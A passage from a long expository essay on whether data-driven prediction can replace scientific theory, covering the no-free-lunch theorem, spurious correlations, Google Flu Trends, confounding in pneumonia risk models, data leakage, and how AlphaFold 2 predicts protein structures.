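A mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, supports part of this. Suppose an observer describes each day by three yes-or-no facts, such as whether the pressure is falling, which gives eight kinds of day. She has seen six kinds and knows which of them bring storms. Each of the other two may or may not bring storms, which leaves four possibilities. Whatever she predicts, she will be right about both kinds in one of these possibilities, right about only one kind in two of them, and wrong about both in the last. Her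 average is 50 percent, no better than chance. The theorem extends this to every learning method and every yes-or-no problem. A method can do better than chance on new cases only if some patterns are more likely than others and the method favors the likely ones, a preference called its inductive bias.

Programmers can build in a bias without noticing. Norvig retells an old story about a student who wired a neural network at random so that it would have no preconceptions about tic-tac-toe. His teacher, Marvin Minsky, shut his eyes and, when asked why, said, "So that the room will be empty." He meant that the network still had preconceptions, but the student didn't know what they were.

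But the bias doesn't have to come from a theory of the subject. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measure the complexity of a data set by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Nearly all possible data sets are about as complex as they could be. At most one in 512 binary strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least ten digits shorter than the string. The data people collect are far simpler, and neural networks are also biased toward simple patterns. Networks designed for photographs learned to predict things like airline delays after the researchers rearranged the tables of data into images. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probabilities to simpler number sequences, and so did similar models that had not been trained.

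*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Grünwald 2022) argues that the theorem is alarming only to people who think algorithms learn from data alone. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses a bias, and we can reasonably ask only that they do as well as possible with the model they are given. So Pereira was right that data are never enough on their own. He was less right about where the constraints must come from, because a general preference for simplicity has turned out to work for a surprising range of problems.

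### People decide what to record

Scientists also use theory before they give an algorithm any data. For example, the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, produces more data than the petabytes Anderson wrote about. In *What Good is a Theory?*, Carroll (2008) quotes figures from before the collider started. It would generate 10 petabytes a second but store only 15 petabytes a year, or a second and a half of its output. Physicists have to decide almost instantly which collisions to keep, based largely on what their theories imply is interesting.

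People also choose the categories. Someone who trains a network to recognize diseases in scans has to give it scans that doctors have labeled, and those labels reflect current ideas about which diseases exist. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* criticizes a "theory-free ideal" in machine learning for hiding these choices.

This refutes the claim that data-driven science is free of theory, but it does little to refute the claim that a predictor can replace theories once the data have been selected. Babylonian astronomers had ideas about which events in the sky were worth recording, yet their scheme predicted eclipses without explaining them. Relying on theory to select data is also risky, because the collider's filters might discard something that no physicist expected.

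### How many correlations are accidents?

In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) argue against Anderson using Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies patterns that must appear in anything large enough. For example, every string of nine binary digits contains three equally spaced digits that are the same. The eight digits 01100110 avoid this, but adding a 0 puts zeros in positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts ones in positions 3, 6 and 9. This holds whether the digits record rainfall or coin tosses. Longer patterns also become unavoidable in long enough strings, so a large database must contain regularities that mean nothing.

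An example with invented numbers shows how serious the problem can be. A researcher records 1,000 variables for a group of patients, which gives 499,500 pairs. Only 100 pairs are really related. Her test detects all of these, but it also wrongly reports a relationship for 5 percent of the unrelated pairs. She then retests the pairs that passed on a second group of patients, and those that pass again on a third.

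| Groups tested | Real pairs left | False pairs left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 24,970 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 100 | 1,249 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 62 | 62% |

Almost everything the researcher finds in one group of patients is due to chance. But she eliminates most of these chance findings by testing them on new patients, without a theory.

Adding variables to a data set produces more accidental correlations, while adding patients makes each of them weaker. Among half a million unrelated pairs of variables, the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.45 with 100 patients and about 0.05 with 10,000, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Anderson's optimism is therefore more reasonable for a data set with a few measurements on millions of people than for the reverse.

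Calude and Longo make the stronger claim that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and show that nearly all possible large databases are random in the sense that no program can compress them much. The probability that a randomly chosen string of 2,048 binary digits can be shortened by 13.6 percent is less than 1 in 10⁸². But they took the 13.6 percent figure from a comparison of compression programs, where it was the best average saving. Programs regularly shorten ordinary files by that much, because those files are not drawn at random from all possible strings. Goldblum and colleagues' answer to the no-free-lunch theorem also applies here.

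Calude and Longo have another argument, about forecasting by analogy with the past. If 100 numbered balls start in one of two urns, and every second a ball chosen at random is moved to the other urn, all the balls will eventually be back in the first urn. But the average wait is about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or three trillion times the age of the universe, so nobody could forecast this system by waiting for an exact repetition. A few hours of records are enough, however, to forecast how many balls will be in the first urn a second from now, since that depends only on how many are there already. The difficulty is knowing which facts can be ignored, which takes a theory, a good inductive bias or luck.

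### Chance is not the main problem

Anderson assumed that scientists look for mechanisms to rule out coincidence. *The End of Theory?*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), accepts that enough data can do that. But a correlation that isn't a coincidence can still have several possible explanations. Suppose people who eat spinach have stronger muscles. Spinach may strengthen them. But perhaps people in poor health dislike spinach, or one illness causes both weak muscles and the dislike. Spinach might even harm sick people, in which case advising everyone to eat more would be a mistake. Even a billion records of what people eat might not rule out any of these possibilities.

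This is the best objection to "correlation supersedes causation", and collecting more data of the same kind does not overcome it. A company like Google can often collect a different kind of data by showing a new page design to randomly chosen users and comparing their behavior with that of other users. The company then learns what effect the design has without learning why. So people who act on data may not need to know the mechanism, but they still need to find out what causes what.

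Other critics objected that Anderson had misunderstood what science is for. The physicist Sean Carroll replied that hypotheses are "the whole point" of science because they give us understanding. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci argued in 2009 that science is about explaining patterns as well as finding them. The Nature Methods editorial *Defining the Scientific method* (2009) asked whether collecting parts lists and correlations without functional models counts as science, and answered with "a qualified no".

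A reader who wants only correct answers can dismiss this as a dispute over a word. Carroll's example of Kepler and Newton is harder to dismiss, because Newton's laws yield Kepler's rules and also give correct answers about many things those rules do not cover.

Still others pointed out that scientists use large data sets to test hypotheses. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012 by searching enormous numbers of collisions for traces of it. The same year, a project called ENCODE reported that about 80 percent of human DNA has some biochemical function, although many biologists had thought most of it was useless. Michael White and his colleagues then tested 1,300 random DNA sequences and found that most of them would count as functional by similar criteria. Their test depended on a hypothesis about what useless DNA would look like, which more data from the project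 would not have provided.

These cases show that hypotheses and large data sets work well together, as Succi and Coveney (2019) also conclude in *Big data*, but not that research must start with a hypothesis. Patrick Brown and David Botstein, pioneers of a technique for measuring the activity of thousands of genes at once, argued in 1999 that exploring a genome should depend as little as possible on models, because the aim is to find things nobody expected.

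### Chomsky and Norvig on what counts as success

In 2011, at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked the linguist Noam Chomsky about the growing use of statistics in the study of language. Chomsky replied, according to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, that some researchers had adopted a notion of success new to science, "approximating unanalyzed data". He said that someone could analyze many hours of film of bees swarming and predict what the bees will do next better than any bee scientist. Bee scientists would not care, he said, because they want to know how bees communicate, which they study through experiments such as making bees fly to an island to see whether they leave an odor trail.

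Chomsky accepted statistics when researchers combined it with facts about language. In 1955 he suggested that listeners could find where words end by noticing where the next sound becomes hard to predict. His former student Charles Yang showed that in English this method finds syllables instead. It works much better with the constraint that each word has one main stress.

Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, replied that scientists have always tried to describe the world accurately as well as explain it. He looked through then-current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged that all of the work was more about accurate modeling than insight, though he admitted he might be biased. He thought Chomsky's real objection was to Breiman's algorithmic culture. He also argued that neat rules can be wrong. In a trillion words of text, "I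 before E" is right 79 percent of the time, and adding "except after C" reduces that to 75 percent.

Chomsky argued in 1957 that statistics could not explain why "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, since neither had ever occurred. In 2001 Pereira trained a statistical model on newspapers and found that it gave the grammatical version a probability 200,000 times higher. Norvig used a cruder model, trained only on books published before 1955, and got a ratio of about 10,000. But Norvig agreed with Chomsky that a model that uses only the previous few words cannot capture some grammatical relationships. In "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles", the verb has to match "she", which is too far back for such a model to use, though modern language models use much more of the preceding text.

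One of Norvig's own examples supports Chomsky. When the nine justices of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with every other. For $n$ justices the number of handshakes is $n(n-1)/2$, and a table with entries for zero to nine justices gives the same numbers. Norvig says the formula and the table are the same theory. But if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45 handshakes, while the table would have no entry. Norvig treats this case as a reason to find the formula more useful. By the definition of explanation used here, it is also a reason to say that the formula's derivation explains the number and the table does not.

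Chomsky said in 2011 that he knew of no statistical successes that did not build in properties of language. Language models are now a counterexample, because they learned grammar from text without their designers supplying any. His distinction between predicting and explaining has held up better. Large models learn from trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps tens of millions, so the models show that grammar can be learned from text but not that children learn it the same way.

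### What survives of Anderson's claim

Anderson was right that a predictor can succeed in a complicated subject without a human theory of it. He was also right that researchers could increasingly start from patterns in data and look for hypotheses afterwards. He was too cautious about translation. His Klingon example assumed plenty of translated text for every pair of languages, but in 2016 Google described a neural network that could translate between two languages without any examples of that pair, because it had learned from translations between each of them and a third language.

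Anderson was wrong that scientists could stop using models, since Google's systems are models, and that correlation could replace causation. Translation also suits his argument unusually well. People can check the output, a translation does not change what the original meant, and most words keep their meaning from one year to the next. Epidemics are much less stable. Less than five months after his essay, Google launched Google Flu Trends to track flu epidemics from people's searches.

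## When prediction from data alone failed, 2009–2020

Google built Flu Trends to track flu faster than the official statistics. Every week the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures lag by one to two weeks. Many people search the web when they feel ill, and Google could count their searches within about a day.

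Its engineers started with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and did not tell their program which of them had to do with flu. For each query, in each of nine regions, they fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{I}{1-I} = \alpha\,\ln\frac{Q}{1-Q} + \varepsilon$$

where $I$ is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness in a given week, $Q$ is the query's share of all searches, $\alpha$ is a fitted number and $\varepsilon$ is the error. They ranked the queries by how well the equation matched weeks left out of the fitting, and found that adding the top 45 together worked best. Searches for high school basketball ranked in the top 100, because the basketball season coincides with the flu season.

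The engineers fitted the final equation to data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on 42 later weeks. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. Google launched the service in November 2008, and five months later a new H1N1 flu virus, known as swine flu, reached the United States.

### Too low, then too high

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the correlation fell to 0.29 during the first wave of the pandemic. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reported that Flu Trends picked up only about 3 percent of the extra doctor visits that this wave caused nationwide.

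Nearly half of the searches that Flu Trends counted were about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, found that people searched for these less than expected during the pandemic. The pandemic wave also came in spring and summer, when people who catch flu may use different search terms. The engineers' 1,152 data points came from 128 weeks in nine regions and covered only four winters. With 50 million queries to choose from, they were likely to find some that followed winter more closely than they followed flu.

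Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 queries, most of which contained the word "flu". The new model matched the first wave with a correlation of 0.95, but the engineers had fitted it to that wave. From August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In one week of January 2013, it put flu-like illness at 10.56 percent of doctor visits, while the CDC reported 4.52 percent, but its estimates for that season still rose and fell closely with the CDC's figures. Correlation does not detect this kind of error, because estimates that are always double the true values correlate perfectly with the true values.

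In *Google Disease Trends*, Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues attributed the high estimate to healthy people who searched for flu because of heavy media coverage. The system removed sudden surges in searches, which usually lasted three to seven days, but not a surge that lasted all season. Refitting the same model with data up to 2012 would have reduced the January estimate to 8.21 percent. A different statistical method would have reduced it to 5.82 percent, but the engineers chose that method after they knew the correct figure.

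The political scientist David Lazer (2014) and three coauthors doubted that one winter's news could explain two years of overestimates. They suspected that Google's changes to its search engine had contributed. In June 2011 the company reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Both changes probably led more people to search for flu, and searches for flu treatments did rise and fall with the errors in Flu Trends. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the list of queries that Flu Trends used. It had reason to keep the list secret, because searches for one query rose immediately after *The New York Times* printed it in 2008.

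### Repeating last week's number

Lazer's team also compared Flu Trends with a simple model that used only old CDC reports and the time of year. The average error was 0.486 percentage points for Flu Trends and 0.311 for the simple model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches contained information missing from the CDC reports.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested an even simpler rule, which predicts that this week's figure will equal last week's. From 2007 to 2015, when Google shut the service down, this rule had an average error of 0.20 points, against 0.38 for Flu Trends. The comparison is slightly unfair because it uses the CDC's final figures, which sometimes included revisions made after forecasters would have needed them. With the figures as first published, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and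 0.42 for Flu Trends.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues conclude that simple rules often forecast better than complicated models. In *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, the economist Jennifer Castle doubts that simplicity is the reason and suggests adaptability instead. One of the original team's results supports her. Predicting that this week will resemble the same week last year is as simple as using last week's figure, but its average error was 0.73 points, and it missed the swine flu. Last week's figure works because it already reflects whatever has changed, including a new virus.

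### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

Hospitals that use a model to choose treatments affect what happens to their patients. This creates a problem that Flu Trends did not have, because its estimates could not affect how many people had flu that week.

In the mid-1990s a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC (area under the curve) is here the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

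Another program in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because doctors considered these patients to be in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner. But a hospital that relied on the rule might have sent patients with asthma home.

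The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew how to correct this, for example by leaving asthma out, but they could not read the networks and so did not know what other patterns needed correcting. They therefore used logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing one coefficient.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a model to 14,199 of the project's patients, of whom 10.86 percent had died. The model adds up a separate curve for each variable, plus a few for pairs of variables. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846, so here, as in Rudin's examples, the readable model was no less accurate. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps because doctors treat those patients more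 aggressively too.

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) still considers the model a good one for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. But a hospital choosing who gets that care needs to know what would happen to patients without it.

### Seeing and doing, in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has treated 1,000 asthmatics with pneumonia. Most arrived severely ill and went to intensive care, but 40 of the severe cases did not because no beds were free.

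| Condition on arrival | Intensive care | No intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Severe (800 patients) | 38 of 760 died (5%) | 16 of 40 died (40%) |
| Mild (200 patients) | 2 of 40 died (5%) | 8 of 160 died (5%) |
| All (1,000 patients) | 40 of 800 died (5%) | 24 of 200 died (12%) |

In total 64 patients died, or 6.4 percent. If 11 percent of other pneumonia patients die, a model given only patients' asthma status will correctly predict that asthmatics are less likely to die. But a manager could not use the table's 12 percent death rate for patients outside intensive care to predict what would happen if the hospital stopped giving asthmatics intensive care. Doctors chose which patients to keep out, and most of those patients were only mildly ill.

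The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks an intervention with the word $do$. The observed probability of death and the probability after an intervention are

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{no intensive care}) = 0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.12$$

$$P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{no intensive care})) = 0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.33$$

Both lines use the same death rates, 40 percent for severe cases and 5 percent for mild ones, but weight them differently. Only 20 percent of the patients who went without intensive care were severe cases, compared with 80 percent of all the asthmatics. If the hospital closed intensive care to asthmatics, it should expect 330 deaths per 1,000 instead of 64.

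Statisticians call severity a confounder because it affects both the treatment and the outcome. The second calculation works only because the hospital recorded severity and nothing else that affects survival influenced who got a bed. Without a record of severity, no algorithm could calculate the 33 percent from this table, however many patients the table covered. A randomized trial could estimate it, but would mean withholding intensive care from people who need it. Caruana likewise says that collecting the right data on the real patients would be unethical.

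### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas had described a related problem in 1976. He argued that equations fitted to past behavior do not reliably predict the effects of a new policy, because people's behavior depends partly on the policy they expect. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, generalized Friedman's warning about the Phillips curve.

An invented economy shows how this works. Let $u$ be unemployment, $\pi$ inflation and $\pi^e$ the inflation people expect, all in percent, and suppose that

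$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Inflation varies around 2 percent for decades, and people expect 2 percent. The data then follow the line $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$, and an economist who knows only the data will predict that 8 percent inflation would reduce unemployment to 2 percent. If the government adopts 8 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 percent once people expect it, because the term in brackets is then zero.

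The asthma pattern also came from people's behavior, in this case doctors', and it would have disappeared once hospitals used it to change that behavior. Lucas wanted economists to model things that a policy does not change, such as people's preferences. This requires theory, but theories can be wrong too, and few economists who built such models foresaw the financial crisis of 2008.

### Thirteen thousand parameters against two

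In 2018 a neural network seemed to forecast aftershocks better than a standard physical criterion. DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, divided the rock around 118 large earthquakes into 5-kilometer cubes. They calculated how each earthquake had changed the stress in each cube, and trained the network to predict from 12 stress values whether the cube would have an aftershock within a year. On earthquakes withheld from training, the network's AUC was 0.849. The physical criterion, based on whether the change in stress makes a fault more likely to slip, scored only 0.583. But aftershocks are rare in any one cube, and only 6 percent of the cubes the network flagged had one.

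The network had 13,451 parameters. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, got an AUC of 0.85 from a logistic regression with two parameters, whose only input was the sum of the sizes of the stress changes. They then replaced stress with two quantities that are easier to measure, the distance $r$ from the rupture and the average slip $d$ along it, both in meters. This model had three parameters and an AUC of 0.86. Rewritten in terms of odds, it is approximately

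$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{10.18}\,\frac{\sqrt{d}}{r}$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of an aftershock. Doubling the distance halves the odds, and four times as much slip doubles them. Seismologists already knew that aftershocks become rarer with distance from the rupture, as Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, explains.

DeVries and colleagues had themselves noticed that a few simple measures of stress could account for more than 98 percent of the variation in the network's forecast for an idealized fault. They took this as a physical insight from machine learning, but the same group had already reached an AUC of about 0.85 with such measures in 2017, without a network. The network predicted as well as reported, but the group had compared it with a weak baseline.

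In *Stand Up for Best Practices*, the data scientist Rajiv Shah (2019) made the more serious accusation that information about the test earthquakes had leaked into the training data. He noticed that the network did much better on the test set than on the training set, which is unusual. The journal *Nature* declined to correct the paper. Mignan and Broccardo used the same data, so if Shah was right, the leak probably inflated the scores of the simple models too, and their comparison would still be valid.

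### Recognizing the hospital

Also in 2018, John Zech and his colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Doctors had found pneumonia in about 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1 percent of the NIH ones. A network trained on images from both places had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from those places, but only 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

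This probably happened because the network could use signs of where an image came from, such as the metal markers technicians place in the picture. Zech's team showed that a network could identify the hospital almost perfectly. Ranking patients only by hospital would have given an AUC of 0.86. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, because it gives correct answers in the original data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Testing on images from the same hospitals could not reveal the problem, as with the barometer rule from the coast.

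### When the answers leak into the exam

Data leakage can also make a test score too high. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares leakage to giving students the answers before an exam. It gives the example of a study that seemed to predict which songs would become hits, but whose model was tested on data too similar to its training data.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan keep a list of such cases in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. By May 2024 it covered 648 affected papers in 30 fields. The simplest kind of leakage occurs when researchers fail to separate the test set from the training data, for instance by putting copies of one patient's scan in both. Another occurs when a model uses a variable that reveals the outcome. For example, a program that predicts high blood pressure from a patient's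 medicines will do very well if they include blood-pressure pills. Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as leakage when a test set does not represent the cases a study makes claims about, a problem that overlaps with distribution shift.

The number of papers does not show how common leakage is, because reviewers tend to look where they suspect problems. But leakage was the norm in some fields. One review found errors of this kind in 156 of 171 papers that predicted court decisions or other legal outcomes. Kapoor and Narayanan also reexamined four studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars better than logistic regression. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no longer substantially better in any of the four studies.

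### The Fragile Families Challenge

Matthew Salganik and fellow sociologists at Princeton set up a contest that ruled out many of these problems. It used data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed several thousand American children, most of them born to unmarried parents, since about 2000. In 2017 contestants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, recorded from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. Contestants saw the outcomes for half the families. The organizers used another eighth for a running scoreboard and kept the remaining three eighths hidden until the end.

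They scored the predictions by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y$ is the true outcome, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average among the families that contestants had seen. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores about 0.

Of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions, the best achieved an $R^2$ of about 0.2 for hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An $R^2$ of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than it would be from always predicting the average, because the square root of 0.8 is 0.89. For an $R^2$ of 0.05, it is less than 3 percent smaller. The best teams did only slightly better than the organizers' simple regressions, which used four variables that a sociologist had chosen. The size of the errors depended mostly on the family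 and very little on the method.

This does not rule out a better method. Contestants had only about 2,100 families to learn from, and surveys miss much of what happens in a child's life. But neither machine learning nor sociological theory yielded a strong pattern, including any that sociologists had overlooked.

### Would a theory have helped?

Causal knowledge was needed to catch the mistake in the asthma problem, but it did not have to be deep. Someone who knew where hospitals send asthmatics could see the mistake without knowing how asthma affects the lungs. Under the Lucas critique, forecasters also need some account of why people behave as they do. David Cox had warned Breiman about forecasts of this kind, in which the conditions change.

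Whether subject knowledge would have helped with distribution shift depends on what changed. An epidemiologist knows that a new flu virus can spread in summer because few people are immune to it, and could have objected to a model fitted only to winter flu. But nobody could have predicted from a theory of influenza that Google was about to redesign its search page. Knowing what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray would have helped researchers suspect that the network was using a shortcut, but they could also have found the problem by testing it at another hospital.

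Leakage is mostly a failure to keep training and test records apart, so theory is of limited use against it, although someone who knows a subject well may notice that a result is too good to be true. In the aftershock case, the criterion from physical theory did worst of all, scoring little better than chance, while the model that used distance and slip relied on an empirical regularity. Mignan thinks the physical criterion might do as well as that model if researchers calculated the stress differently, but he calls this speculation.

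### Newer methods, and forecasts that lasted

These problems persist in more powerful models. Wouter van Amsterdam and his colleagues showed in 2025 that a medical model can harm patients and still look accurate. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly, those patients may do badly because they did not receive it, which seems to confirm the prediction. In the same year, Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft found that leading AI models often answered image-based medical questions correctly even without the images. A good score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan. Learned weather models also have difficulty with storms stronger than those in their training data.

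In seismology, a benchmark called EarthquakeNPP, first released in 2024, compared neural networks with the standard statistical model of how earthquakes trigger one another. None of the networks forecast better than that model, which includes a rule Fusakichi Omori found in 1894 for how the daily number of aftershocks declines. Seismologists still use the rule without agreeing on why it holds.

Businesses have also kept using forecasts with little theory behind them. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe managers at an airline who assumed that a customer who had bought nothing for nine months would not return. The rule was wrong for 23 percent of customers, compared with 27 percent for a standard statistical model. At a clothing company, the same rule was wrong for 17 percent of customers and the model for 25 percent. At an online music store, where the rule used a different cutoff, the two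 methods did equally well.

Flu forecasting recovered as well. In *Twitter*, a reply to critics, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) wrote that the problems of Flu Trends were not inherent in big data. Mauricio Santillana and his coauthors (2014) proposed a method that reselects its search queries and refits itself every week as CDC reports arrive. Santillana later helped develop a successor, ARGO, which combined searches with past CDC figures and was more accurate than Flu Trends.

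In 2025 Google researchers described an AI system that writes forecasting programs, scores them on past data and keeps improving the best ones. In a retrospective test on COVID-19 hospital admissions, 14 of its programs beat the CDC's combined forecast, which draws on models from many research teams. Some of the 14 were hybrids of methods those teams had developed, so the system's success depended partly on epidemiologists' knowledge.

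## How AlphaFold predicts protein structures, 2018–2026

AlphaFold is the best-known example of a learned model that succeeded where calculation from theory had failed. Proteins do much of the work in living things, such as digesting food and carrying oxygen. Each protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and each link in the chain is called a residue. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the residues cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape of a single protein can take months or years.

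In 1961 Christian Anfinsen showed that a protein's sequence of residues can determine its shape. He unfolded an enzyme called ribonuclease with chemicals that also broke the four bonds between distant parts of its chain. When he removed the chemicals, the chain folded up again and the enzyme worked. The four bonds join eight residues, which can pair up in 105 ways, so random pairing would have restored the right bonds less than 1 percent of the time. Nothing in the test tube except the chain itself could have guided the folding. There are exceptions, such as proteins that fold only with the help of other proteins.

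A few years later Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain cannot find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 residues could take five positions, the chain would have 5¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or nearly 10⁷⁰. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, put the time for a random search at about 10⁵² years, while most small proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds. The usual explanation is that partly folded shapes tend to have less energy than the loose chain, so the chain moves toward its final shape rather than searching at random.

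People use "the protein folding problem" for three different questions: what shape the protein chain ends up in, how it gets there, and which forces make that shape the most stable. Answering the first takes only a prediction, while answering the other two requires a mechanism, so someone could predict every shape correctly without knowing how or why any protein folds. AlphaFold, a series of neural networks from the company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), predicts the final shape.

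### Blind tests and two ways to predict

Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organizers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured but not published. Contestants therefore cannot accidentally train on the answers, a mistake researchers in many other fields have made. The judges also do not know who made each prediction, according to *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking*.

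The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula as

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where $P_n$ is the percentage of residues that lie within $n$ ångströms of their measured positions. If 60 percent of a protein's residues are within 1 ångström, 80 percent within 2, 95 percent within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is about 84. Bouatta and colleagues explain that a score of 70 roughly means that the overall shape is right, 90 that the atomic details are too, and above 95 that the prediction is as good as a measurement.

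Some contestants worked from physics. In principle, a computer can calculate the forces between all the atoms and follow their motion until the chain settles. But the calculation is enormous, and the formulas for the forces are only approximate. By the time AlphaFold 2 appeared, even with specially built computers, researchers had simulated the folding of only proteins of about 10 to 80 residues, while many proteins have several hundred.

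By around 2010, as *Starting at Go* recounts, researchers were turning to evolutionary evidence to predict protein structures. Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes, so a measured shape can serve as a template for its relatives. Related sequences are useful even when nobody has measured any of their shapes. In an invented example, biologists line up the sequences of 1,000 related proteins. At each of positions 12 and 85, half the proteins have a positively charged residue and half have a negatively charged one. If the positions varied independently, the two charges would be opposite in about 500 proteins. If they are opposite in 960, the two residues probably touch when the protein is folded. Opposite charges attract, so a mutation that reverses one charge weakens the contact, and natural selection then favors a mutation that reverses the other.

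Two residues can also vary together because both touch a third, so researchers fitted statistical models to separate direct contacts from indirect ones. The first AlphaFold, which won the 2018 contest, used a neural network to turn these patterns into a table of probable distances between residues. A separate step then searched for a shape that fitted the table. On proteins with no recognizable relative of known shape, AlphaFold's median score was 58.9, compared with about 40 for the best group two years earlier. But the predicted distances could contradict one another, and nobody could train the two steps together.

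### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind entered a completely different system in 2020, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. The program first searches databases, one of which covers 2.2 billion sequences, for relatives of the protein. It lines up the relatives in a table with a row for each protein and a column for each position, and adds any measured shapes of close relatives. Earlier programs reduced such a table to a set of correlations. AlphaFold 2 takes in the table itself, and it learned in training which patterns are useful. In one training exercise, the engineers hid some residues and had the network fill them in, which is easier if it has learned how positions vary together.

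The program keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of residues, or 10,000 entries for a chain of 100. Each entry is a list of numbers about how the two residues are related, from which the network can estimate the distance between them. Both tables pass through a stack of 48 blocks that Jumper and colleagues call the Evoformer. In each block, patterns among the sequences alter the pair entries, and the pair entries influence how the network combines information from the sequences. The network combines this information using attention, a method from language models in which a network compares each item with the others and draws mostly on those it has learned to treat as relevant.

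Distances in space constrain one another. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A cannot be more than 11 from C. The engineers therefore had the network update the entry for each pair by looking at triangles. In simplified form, one of the updates is

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + \sum_k a_{ik}\,b_{jk}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the entry for residues $i$ and $j$, and $a_{ik}$ and $b_{jk}$ are numbers the network calculates from the entries that link $i$ and $j$ to a third residue $k$. The formula does not force the distances to agree, but it makes agreement easier to learn.

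Next, the network's structure module builds the protein's shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid triangle of three atoms. All the triangles start at the same point and face the same way, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds. Neighboring residues don't have to stay attached during this process, so the module can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. By design, rotating the whole protein only rotates the predicted structure, so the network doesn't have to learn from examples that a rotated protein is still the same protein.

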